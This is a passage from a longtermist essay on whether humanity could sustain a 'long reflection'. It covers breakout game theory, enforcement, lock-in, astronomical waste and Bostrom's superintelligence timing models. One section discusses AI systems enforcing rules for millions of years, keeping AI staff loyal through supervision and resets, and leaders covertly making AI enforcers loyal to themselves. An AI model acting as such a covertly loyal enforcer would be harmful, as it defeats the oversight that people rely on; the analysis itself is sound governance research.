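The government does better by waiting as long as p is below about 29%. Above that, fear is reason enough to break out, and each government that prepares to do so frightens the others. But confidence can spread in the same way. If every government believes that p is 5%, they all do better by waiting, so Stocker's conclusion that everyone would know the reflection had no chance of being finished is too strong. Enforcement also helps by reducing what a government gains from breaking out. If breaking out were worth only 20 points, governments would wait until p reached 86%.

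Over a long period it would be difficult to keep p low. Suppose that ten countries or companies are able to break out, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The restraint survives the year only if all ten hold back, so:

Chance that the restraint holds = 0.999^(10 × number of years)

Suppose each of ten governments has a 0.1% chance per year of abandoning restraint. The chance that all ten are still holding back after 1,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. A government that looked 20 years ahead would see a 16% chance that at least one of the other nine would abandon restraint, and would wait, while one that looked 40 years ahead would see a 30% chance and act first. In this example, thinking further ahead gives governments a reason to break the long reflection, even though the reflection relies on people who think far ahead.

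The calculation assumes that the ten decide independently and that their number and chances stay the same. If all ten always acted together, they would count as one, and the restraint would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the technology became cheap enough for a thousand groups to use, the restraint would probably fail within a year.

Above all, the calculation assumes that nobody can stop a breach.

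| Share of attempts that enforcers stop | Chance of holding for 1,000 years | Chance of holding for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 22,000 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Good enforcement could therefore preserve the restraint, but people would struggle to know whether theirs was good enough. They would see only about ten attempts in 1,000 years, far too few to tell a system that stops 99% of them from one that stops 99.9%.

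In the same Forethought essay that discusses the solar system, MacAskill argues more hopefully that countries agreeing to slow down can watch each other and keep responding to what they see. The United States could promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and China could do the same once it saw that the Americans were keeping their promise. Cheating for one year would gain little, and the other country could respond the next year. A launch to the stars is different because a single launch might decide the outcome before the other country could respond. An agreement would therefore work better if it limited the slow and visible preparations, such as factories on asteroids, as well as the launch itself.

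### Three ways out of the race

Competition has pushed humanity into enormous changes before. Assadi gives the example of farming in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land, so they tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for humanity. Assadi calls a future that comes about like this an evolutionary future, and he finds three conditions that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders.

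If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Someone who gives each a 70% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are missing too, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 34% or more. Assadi argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three before they can dismiss the danger, though he doesn't argue for any particular figure.

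A world government could forbid a practice that gives its users an advantage. Countries might form one gradually by giving international bodies the power to use force, which the International Atomic Energy Agency lacks today. One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. A long reflection would need a world government for much less than a million years, and Assadi points out that even a million years is only a small part of the time the Earth has left.

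Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Enforcement was easier for them than it would be for countries in a long reflection, because anyone who found another boat in his spot knew at once that somebody was cheating, and a day of cheating didn't give the cheater lasting control of the fishing grounds.

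Countries could make their promises more credible by depositing large sums with a third party, which would keep the money of any country that broke the agreement. But no deposit could match the value of a galaxy, so this would work only for smaller breaches. Rivals might also build robots together to enforce a treaty, if each could be sure the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly let a country cheat. The winning program accepted objects containing very little nuclear material as real warheads.

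If defenders had a strong advantage, a society could ignore its competitors and take as long as it liked to think. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands similarly kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. But the same advantage would protect anyone who abandoned restraint. If star systems are easy to defend, the people who stayed at home might be safe while others permanently took everything else. A long reflection for all of humanity therefore depends on one of the other two conditions.

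### How much policing it would take

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is based on the technology he imagined that would ruin any unprepared civilisation, helps to show how strict the enforcement might have to be. He thinks such a technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless it had first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains his terms. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The world is semi-anarchic partly because states can't reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and partly because no one can reliably make countries cooperate against their national interests.

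Policing would have to be extremely reliable. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 800 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about one. Bostrom's remedy combines much stronger preventive policing with much stronger global governance. He considers the danger a reason to expand surveillance, though other considerations could outweigh that reason.

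Bostrom describes what it would take to protect a world where technology advances quickly in many directions. A long reflection would slow some of those advances, so it might need less policing of people who could misuse new inventions but would need more policing of people who wanted to invent them.

In *The Precipice*, Ord hopes for much less than this. He guesses that humanity could be safer with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. He also fears that a world run as one big country could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. Which of them is right depends mostly on how small a group could break out. If breaking out takes a giant data centre or a fleet of spacecraft, inspectors can visit a few hundred sites and leave everyone else alone. But better algorithms might eventually make a home computer enough,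 and then even Ord's minimum would have to include extensive constraints.

### Whether the cure is itself irreversible

Stocker thinks the whole plan fails because people might have to answer some of the long reflection's questions before it starts. For example, they might need a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, to remove the risk of nuclear war. Whether to have either is exactly the kind of question that the long reflection should consider.

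They might also be unable to change the answer. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a global totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier dictatorships because its rulers would have no freer or richer country to compare themselves with. With no foreign rivals, a world dictator could forbid any change that looked dangerous to the regime, including new technology, without falling behind. During a long reflection, the dictator would also have a respectable excuse, because holding back change would already be official policy.

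Robin Hanson made the broadest version of this objection in 2021. His argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary change is often irreversible in practice. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost.
2. Stopping all such change for centuries would take far more coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. It would take a real world government.
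3. People who grew up in a static world devoted to debating values would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal.
4. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision, and the static world might last forever.

The spread of the car is an example of the first step. People chose houses, shops and jobs they could drive to, and whole cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should. Rebuilding those cities now would take generations. To prevent changes like this, a government would have to supervise where people live and shop.

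Ord replies that he would restrict only radical steps, so the car would have been allowed. This greatly weakens Hanson's second step. Countries can ban launches to other stars without regulating where people shop, just as they banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer without controlling the whole chemical industry.

The line between radical and ordinary change is not sharp, though. With enough money and cooperation, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. A useful test is whether people could later undo a step if they agreed to. They could rebuild a city, but they could not recall a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. Human enhancement remains an awkward case. Ord counts genetic improvements to human biology among the changes that might lock in part of humanity's future, but enforcers would have to inspect hospitals as well as launch sites to control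 them. They would also meet much more resistance, because many people would want a treatment that stopped them ageing, while few want to send probes to another galaxy.

Hanson's last two steps still hold in a weaker form despite the reply. Even under a narrow restraint, a society could come to love waiting, and a small group could block the restraint's repeal. But people would have full and changing lives on Earth, so this would be much better than the frozen society he describes. Some agency would also have to decide which steps are radical, and it would have a strong incentive to classify more of them that way, a danger Hanson doesn't emphasise.

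### AI that enforces the rules

Human enforcers grow old, and they can change their minds or take bribes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. The AI need not be superintelligent, but they assume it can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think people could use such AI to build an institution that pursued almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

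First, the institution would store its values without error. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new cases, but an AI could learn the drafters' views in detail and answer questions about them. The institution would keep many copies and repair damaged ones by comparing them with the rest. If each copy had a 1% chance of damage every year, most of a set of three would be damaged in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With nine copies, that would happen about once in 80 million years. This works only if the copies are damaged independently, so they would have to be far apart.

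Second, the institution would keep its AI staff loyal. Their values might change as they learned from experience. The institution could test them in simulated crises, have other systems supervise them and often reset them to an earlier state. Before an important decision, it could run several copies of the original AI and ask them what to do. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the US Constitution.

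Third, it would stop everyone else from interfering. An institution that already dominated the world could run loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people, and use them to watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. The enforcers of a long reflection would need to prevent the same three things.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It would require people to work out how to give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about keeping the staff loyal than about storing the values. They also think such an institution could allow changes made through processes its founders approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and block all others. It could therefore protect a long reflection rather than a fixed set of beliefs.

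This is the best available answer to the breakout arithmetic, but it has two serious problems. AI that could do all human work is very close to the technology that Ord wants to postpone, so the most reliable guard would come from an industry it was supposed to hold back. People would also have to decide who, if anyone, could switch the guard off. Making it impossible to switch off would be one of the most permanent choices in history, made before the reflection began. But any person or group with the power to switch it off could end the restraint, and everyone who wanted to break out would try to capture or persuade them.

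People might also make the choice gradually, without noticing. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more later. In his Forethought essay on lasting change, MacAskill calls the dangerous version of this "lock-in escape velocity". A government could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to more than 10,000 years without anyone having voted for a permanent arrangement.

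### Safeguards against permanence

People who set up a restraint could limit its power in several ways, each of which makes one kind of failure less likely and another more likely.

| Safeguard | Failure it helps to prevent | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | A bad institution lasts because nobody can repeal it | Rivals prepare to break out on the day it lapses |
| Divided powers | One person or country captures the enforcers | A minority blocks every change, including a good one |
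| Rights of exit | People are trapped under an oppressive government | Those who want to break out leave for the place with the weakest controls |
| A fallback bargain | Fear of ending up with nothing starts a race | Today's powerful groups divide up the future |

Expiry dates have worked on a small scale. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements opened after five years, and these came into force four years later. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill would like rules about space and the rights of AI systems to expire too, because nobody yet knows what those rules should be. He suggests that if machines did most of the thinking, a law could expire after a certain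 amount of computation rather than a number of years.

If the ban had to be renewed, every renewal would be a chance to end it by mistake. A reflection that each generation has to extend has the same problem. It would be safer to leave the ban in place and let only the enforcement agency's powers expire. If the agency became corrupt, countries could refuse to renew it and set up another, without anyone gaining the right to launch. They could also give different regions separate agencies whose terms ended in different years, so that at least one was always operating.

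Under divided powers, the people who look for breaches would be separate from those who judge and punish them. Dividing powers matters more when the enforcers are AIs, because a leader might secretly make them loyal to himself, and no soldier could refuse an illegal order. MacAskill suggests that armed forces get their AI from several suppliers and answer to more than one branch of government.

The voting rule largely determines how serious the danger of deadlock is. Suppose ten blocs of countries must decide whether to end the restraint, and the case for ending it is good enough that each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If all ten must agree, the proposal has only an 11% chance of passing. If seven are enough, it has an 88% chance. A bad proposal that each bloc had only a 20% chance of supporting would pass under the seven-bloc rule less than once in a thousand votes. This is a strong reason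 to avoid giving everyone a veto, which is the arrangement Hanson fears. But these figures assume that the blocs vote independently, and they would not. Shared enthusiasm could lead seven of them to agree at once, leaving the other three to live with a permanent step they had opposed.

A right of exit would let people leave a society they hated, and governments that wanted to keep their citizens would have to treat them decently. But it can't include a right to leave for other stars, because that is what the restraint is meant to prevent. MacAskill proposes a clause that would allow travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Mars is a harder case. A message takes at most about 22 minutes to get there, so inspectors on Mars could keep in touch with colleagues on Earth, whereas a message to the nearest star and its reply would take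 more than eight years. Countries could let people settle Mars on condition that inspectors came too. But the settlers might one day expel the inspectors, and Earth would then face a rival with a whole planet to build on.

A fallback bargain on how to share the universe would settle matters if people never agreed. It would also make a breakout less tempting, because a country that was losing ground would know it still had a share coming. MacAskill uses similar reasoning about superintelligence, arguing that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. This holds for anyone who values each extra slice less than the one before. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible, and values the thousandth galaxy as much as the first, would be indifferent between the two offers and would gamble if the odds were slightly better.

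The bargain would also have to work after a breach. If one country had already launched spacecraft, the others could enforce their shares only if they could catch the spacecraft or punish the people left behind. The bargain's terms would still depend on who had power at the time of the negotiations. Negotiators today could reserve most of the universe for groups they hadn't thought of, but somebody would have to guard what they reserved.

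## What the waiting costs

Some of what they reserved would become unreachable while they were still thinking, because the universe is expanding and people can get to fewer galaxies every year. A long delay would also deprive many people alive today of the extra years that faster progress might have given them. Hundreds of generations would have to hold back for the benefit of people they will never meet. How much these drawbacks matter depends mostly on whose lives one counts.

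### Astronomical waste

Stars give off huge amounts of energy that nobody uses. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives that energy could support. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second.

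Minds running at once = 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each of these people lived for about a century, every century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second. He also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind. It assumes ten billion biological people around each star, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

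Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who cares as much about the distant future as about today should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so he thought lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

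Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects his further conclusion that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else, arguing that many other ways of improving the far future could be worth about as much. If humanity can survive and still end up with a much worse future than it might have had, it has another reason to take its time over the choice rather than hurry.

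### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The space between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light sent from Earth today has to cross a gap that grows as it travels, so it will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are now. About 20 billion galaxies are within that distance, fewer than 5% of those we can see.

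The limit moves inwards by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume that people lose is three times the share of the radius:

Share lost each year = 3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion = about 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year, and *The Precipice* gives the same figure. The estimates of losses below are his, except the first, which applies his yearly rate to the usual length of a long reflection.

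| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 or so in our own group |

A reflection of 10,000 years would mean losing tens of thousands of galaxies, a tiny fraction of the 20 billion. Ord bases his upper limit of millions of years on this calculation in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. It takes about five million years to lose 0.1% of the galaxies and fifty million to lose 1%.

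Waiting could easily make up for such losses. The distance spacecraft can reach is proportional to their speed, so the volume they can reach is proportional to the speed cubed. If engineers used the time to raise the top speed from 80% to 81% of the speed of light, people could reach 3.8% more galaxies, enough to offset a delay of about 190 million years.

Many writers instead put the yearly loss at one part in ten billion, a figure that comes from a much simpler argument. In *Astronomical waste*, a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, Christiano (2013) reasoned that the universe is more than ten billion years old, so if it had been losing a much larger share of its value every year, little would be left. The EA Forum's entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, repeats the argument and adds that the observed rates at which space expands and stars burn seem to be about that slow.

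The ten-billion figure is a rule of thumb, while Ord calculated one particular loss and got about twice as much. His figure leaves out the fuel that stars burn in the meantime, but including it would not change the overall picture. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so it uses roughly a ten-billionth of its fuel each year, and smaller stars use theirs far more slowly. It would also matter little if Ord were wrong to assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. The standard model predicts that it will, but some evidence casts doubt on this, and if the acceleration stopped, the limit he describes might not exist.

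Existential risk matters far more than delay on this scale. In the EA Forum entry's comparison, a decade of delay might reduce everything humanity could achieve by a billionth, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over that decade would reduce it by a thousandth on average, a million times as much.

### If somebody else is out there

The yearly loss would be higher if other civilisations were also spreading through space. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region we hope to settle, the less sure we can be that nobody will get there first. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out what would follow if astronomers saw one. Almost any plausible sighting would mean that our expansion would eventually run into that civilisation's. Great distance would help surprisingly little, because light from a billion light-years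 away is very old, and a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light would be close behind it.

A simplified example, which ignores the expansion of space, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that rivals surround us at a distance of two billion light-years, and that they and we would set out today at nearly the speed of light. We would meet halfway, a billion light-years from here. If we left a year late, the border would be half a light-year closer to us:

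Share lost each year = 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 billion = about 1 in 670 million

That is seven or eight times Ord's figure, but we would still lose only 0.0015% of our territory by waiting 10,000 years. We would lose 1% if the rivals were about three million light-years away, only a little further than the Andromeda galaxy. And the lost territory would be wasted only if they made worse use of it than we would. If humanity settled space in a hurry, with bad values, others might have reason to fear us.

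### People who are alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If the population and the death rate stayed the same, about 600 billion people would die during a reflection of 10,000 years, roughly five times as many as have ever been born. Ord's version of the long reflection lets medical research continue, so most of these deaths would not result from waiting. Waiting would add only the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented and the permitted medicine could not, and nobody knows how many that would be.

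Bostrom (2003) recognised that these deaths could change the answer. On a person-affecting view, an action is good or bad because of what it does to particular people, and creating extra happy people does not count in its favour. Someone who holds this view can't simply put safety first, because people now alive might die of old age before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only what would be best for the people alive today.

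He compares humanity to a heart patient who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone or end ageing, after which people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that everyone dies, building superintelligence at once raises life expectancy when:

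(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom next lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose that the risk starts at P and safety work reduces it at a steady rate k. Let m₀ be the annual death rate today, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after success, 1/1,400. Then:

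Best delay in years = (1/k) × ln[P × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Applied to a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

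The longest delays make sense when safety work is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, the risk soon falls enough to launch. In the 10% row, one more year of work at the moment of launch would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in forty would die during that year, and most of them would have lived for centuries if the launch had gone well. The two effects roughly cancel, so there is no reason to wait longer.

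Bostrom then adds complications. People should usually wait longer if they care less about years that are further away, or if they value each extra century of life less than the one before. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to test. The best plan is then often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely.

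The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, someone with five years left should want the launch today, while someone with seventy years left should want to wait about 14 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should set an earlier date.

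None of these delays is close to 1,000 years. After about a century, nearly everyone whose interests the model counts would be dead and would have gained nothing from the wait. On a strictly person-affecting view, the long reflection is therefore a bad idea even if it works perfectly.

### Objections to the timing models

Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, and he warns that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. There are also reasons to doubt the analysis even as an account of what is good for people alive today.

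The models add up years of life across people. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people the launch would kill, rather than the chance that it kills everyone. On that reading, the simplest model implies that killing 97% of humanity would be acceptable if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, and a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. The later models are more cautious, but they still let a large gain for some people make up for the early deaths of others.

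They also treat death as the worst possible outcome. A launch that put a tyrant in permanent control of the world might leave people living for centuries and wishing they were dead. If such outcomes are possible, a longer life is not always a benefit, and the acceptable risk falls.

For defenders of a long reflection, the most useful objection is the one about the death rate. Bostrom points out that waiting would do much less harm if people could slow ageing without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, helped by the narrow tools Ord wants, raised the average time people have left from 40 years to 400, the best delay would rise from 9 years to about 32, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to less than 2%. This assumes the same starting risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year. Anyone who wants humanity to wait therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing. It would also be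 hard to tell dying people to wait until humanity had decided whether longer lives were good.

### The generations in between

Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical writing after the failed revolutions of 1848, attacked the idea that people should suffer now for later progress. Stocker quotes him in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Herzen compared the living to caryatids, the carved women who hold up a building, condemned to support a floor on which others would one day dance. "A goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception", he wrote. He thought workers should at least get their wages, or some pleasure from the work.

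Stocker applies this to the long reflection. It might be best for all the people who will ever live, but it can't be best for many of those who live through it. Philosophers might enjoy it, but others would give up whatever they could have gained from the forbidden technologies to benefit people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

With a population of eight billion and lives of 80 years, a trillion people would live over 10,000 years. If humanity then lasted a billion years, even at its present size and without leaving Earth, that trillion would be one in 100,000 of all the people who ever lived. If the restraint made each of the trillion lives 5% worse, the total loss would equal 50 billion whole lives, but the future would need to be only slightly better to outweigh it. Herzen would not have accepted this calculation, because the people who bear the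 loss don't get the benefit.

Stocker's own test is easier to pass than he suggests, because most generations would get something in return for waiting. Someone who lives for 80 years has about a 14% chance of seeing an existential catastrophe if the risk is one in six per century, but only about a 1 in 12,500 chance if it is one in a million per year. People would also live ordinary lives, with new medicines, new music and children who were likely to grow up. Few parents feel deceived when they make sacrifices for children who will outlive them.

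But the generations would not share the benefits and burdens evenly. The first would remember the danger and feel relieved, while people in the two-hundredth would have been safe all their lives and might notice only what they were missing. If superintelligence still seemed likely to give them another thousand years of life, they would be as tempted by the calculation in Bostrom's simplest model as people are today, and more tempted if the technology had become safer.

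Within each generation, people who were ill or old would have the most to lose by waiting. Bostrom worries that they would rarely be in charge. If decisions always lay with healthy people with decades ahead of them, each new group of leaders could find it sensible to wait a little longer, and the delay might never end. To treat these generations fairly, a reflecting society would have to give its sick and elderly members a real say in when to stop waiting. It would also have to spend heavily on what makes a restrained life good, and not treat its members' happiness as a distraction from the research.

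### When another year is no longer worth it

Some of these costs can be set against the benefit of thinking for longer. Let p(T) be the chance that humanity chooses well after T years of reflection, r the annual risk and c the share of cosmic resources lost each year. If a good choice with all the resources is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing, then:

Value of choosing after T years = p(T) × e^(−(r + c)T)

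The second part multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the share of resources that remains. To find the best T, take the logarithm, which is ln p(T) − (r + c)T. It is highest where its slope is zero:

p′(T) ÷ p(T) = r + c

Here p′(T) is the rate at which p is rising. People should keep thinking as long as the percentage gain in their chance of choosing well from another year exceeds the percentage loss from danger and lost galaxies. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions a similar rule that Binder published in 2021, under which people launch superintelligence once the yearly percentage improvement in its safety falls to the level of the background risk.

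Nobody knows what p(T) looks like, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that:

p(T) = 0.9 − 0.7e^(−T/1000)

Humanity then has a 20% chance of choosing well today and a 64% chance after 1,000 years. The chance approaches 90% but never reaches it. With c at one in ten billion, the best delays are as follows.

| Annual risk while waiting | Best delay | Chance of surviving and choosing well |
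|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 6,700 years | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,100 years | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 440 years | 29% |
| 1 in 550 (one in six per century) | About 190 years | 23% |

In the last row, waiting hardly helps, since acting at once would give 20%. If the annual risk were above 0.35%, or roughly 30% per century, people would do best not to wait at all.

The lost galaxies have almost no effect on how long to wait. If they were the only loss, the best delay would be about 16,000 years, and Ord's larger figure would shorten it by only about 700. Even a risk of one in a million a year causes an expected loss 10,000 times as large as the loss from the shrinking of the reachable universe. This risk includes lock-in, for example if an enforcement agency seized permanent power.

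Stopping too late also matters much more in a dangerous world than in a safe one. At an annual risk of one in a million, waiting 10,000 years instead of 6,700 would lower the chance of a good outcome by only about 0.2 percentage points. At an annual risk of one in 1,000, waiting 10,000 years would leave about a 1 in 24,000 chance of a good outcome.

The speed of moral progress matters as much as the risk. At a risk of one in a million, the best delay would fall to about 900 years if people learned ten times faster, perhaps with the help of AI, and rise to about 44,000 years if they learned ten times more slowly. At a risk of one in 1,000, the slower learners should not wait at all, because the danger would grow faster than their wisdom. If value drift made p fall instead of rise, every extra year would make things worse, even in a safe world.

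### If acting doesn't end the danger

The formula assumes that the danger stops once people have chosen. Some dangers would not. An asteroid could hit the Earth whether people were still thinking or had made up their minds the day before, so the wait is not to blame for that risk. Suppose an annual risk of s would remain after the choice until some distant date, and nearly all the value of the future lies beyond that date. Only the extra danger of waiting then counts:

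p′(T) ÷ p(T) = r − s + c

If the risk is 1 in 1,000 during the wait and still 0.9 in 1,000 afterwards, the best delay rises from about 440 years to about 2,100. Humanity would face most of the danger whether or not it waited, so its chances would be worse than in the table, but it would have less reason to hurry.

The choice itself may also be dangerous, as building superintelligence would be. A constant 10% risk would lower the value of every date by a tenth, so the best date would stay the same. If the risk fell as researchers learned more, people should wait longer than the table suggests.

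### If the living count for more

The table also ignores Bostrom's dying patients. Suppose that a share w of the value of a good choice would go to people alive today, if they lived to see it, and the rest to everyone who comes later. With one in forty of today's people dying each year:

Value of choosing after T years = p(T) × e^(−rT) × [(1 − w) + w × e^(−T/40)]

This leaves out the lost galaxies, which are too few to matter. If only people alive today count, so that w is 1, humanity should act at once. Waiting a year would raise its chance of choosing well by at most 0.35% of the current level, and 2.5% of the people who count would die in that time.

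When both groups count, the best choice jumps from a long wait to almost none as w rises, rather than shortening gradually. This is because a wait of a few centuries loses nearly everyone alive today, and after that there is no further reason to hurry on their account. At an annual risk of one in a million, the long wait remains better until people alive today account for about 78% of the value. The switch comes at about 31% if the annual risk is one in 1,000, and at about 12% if the risk is one in six per century. Most people probably give themselves and their families more weight than that, so they would have little reason to accept a long wait while the world is as dangerous as Ord thinks it is now.
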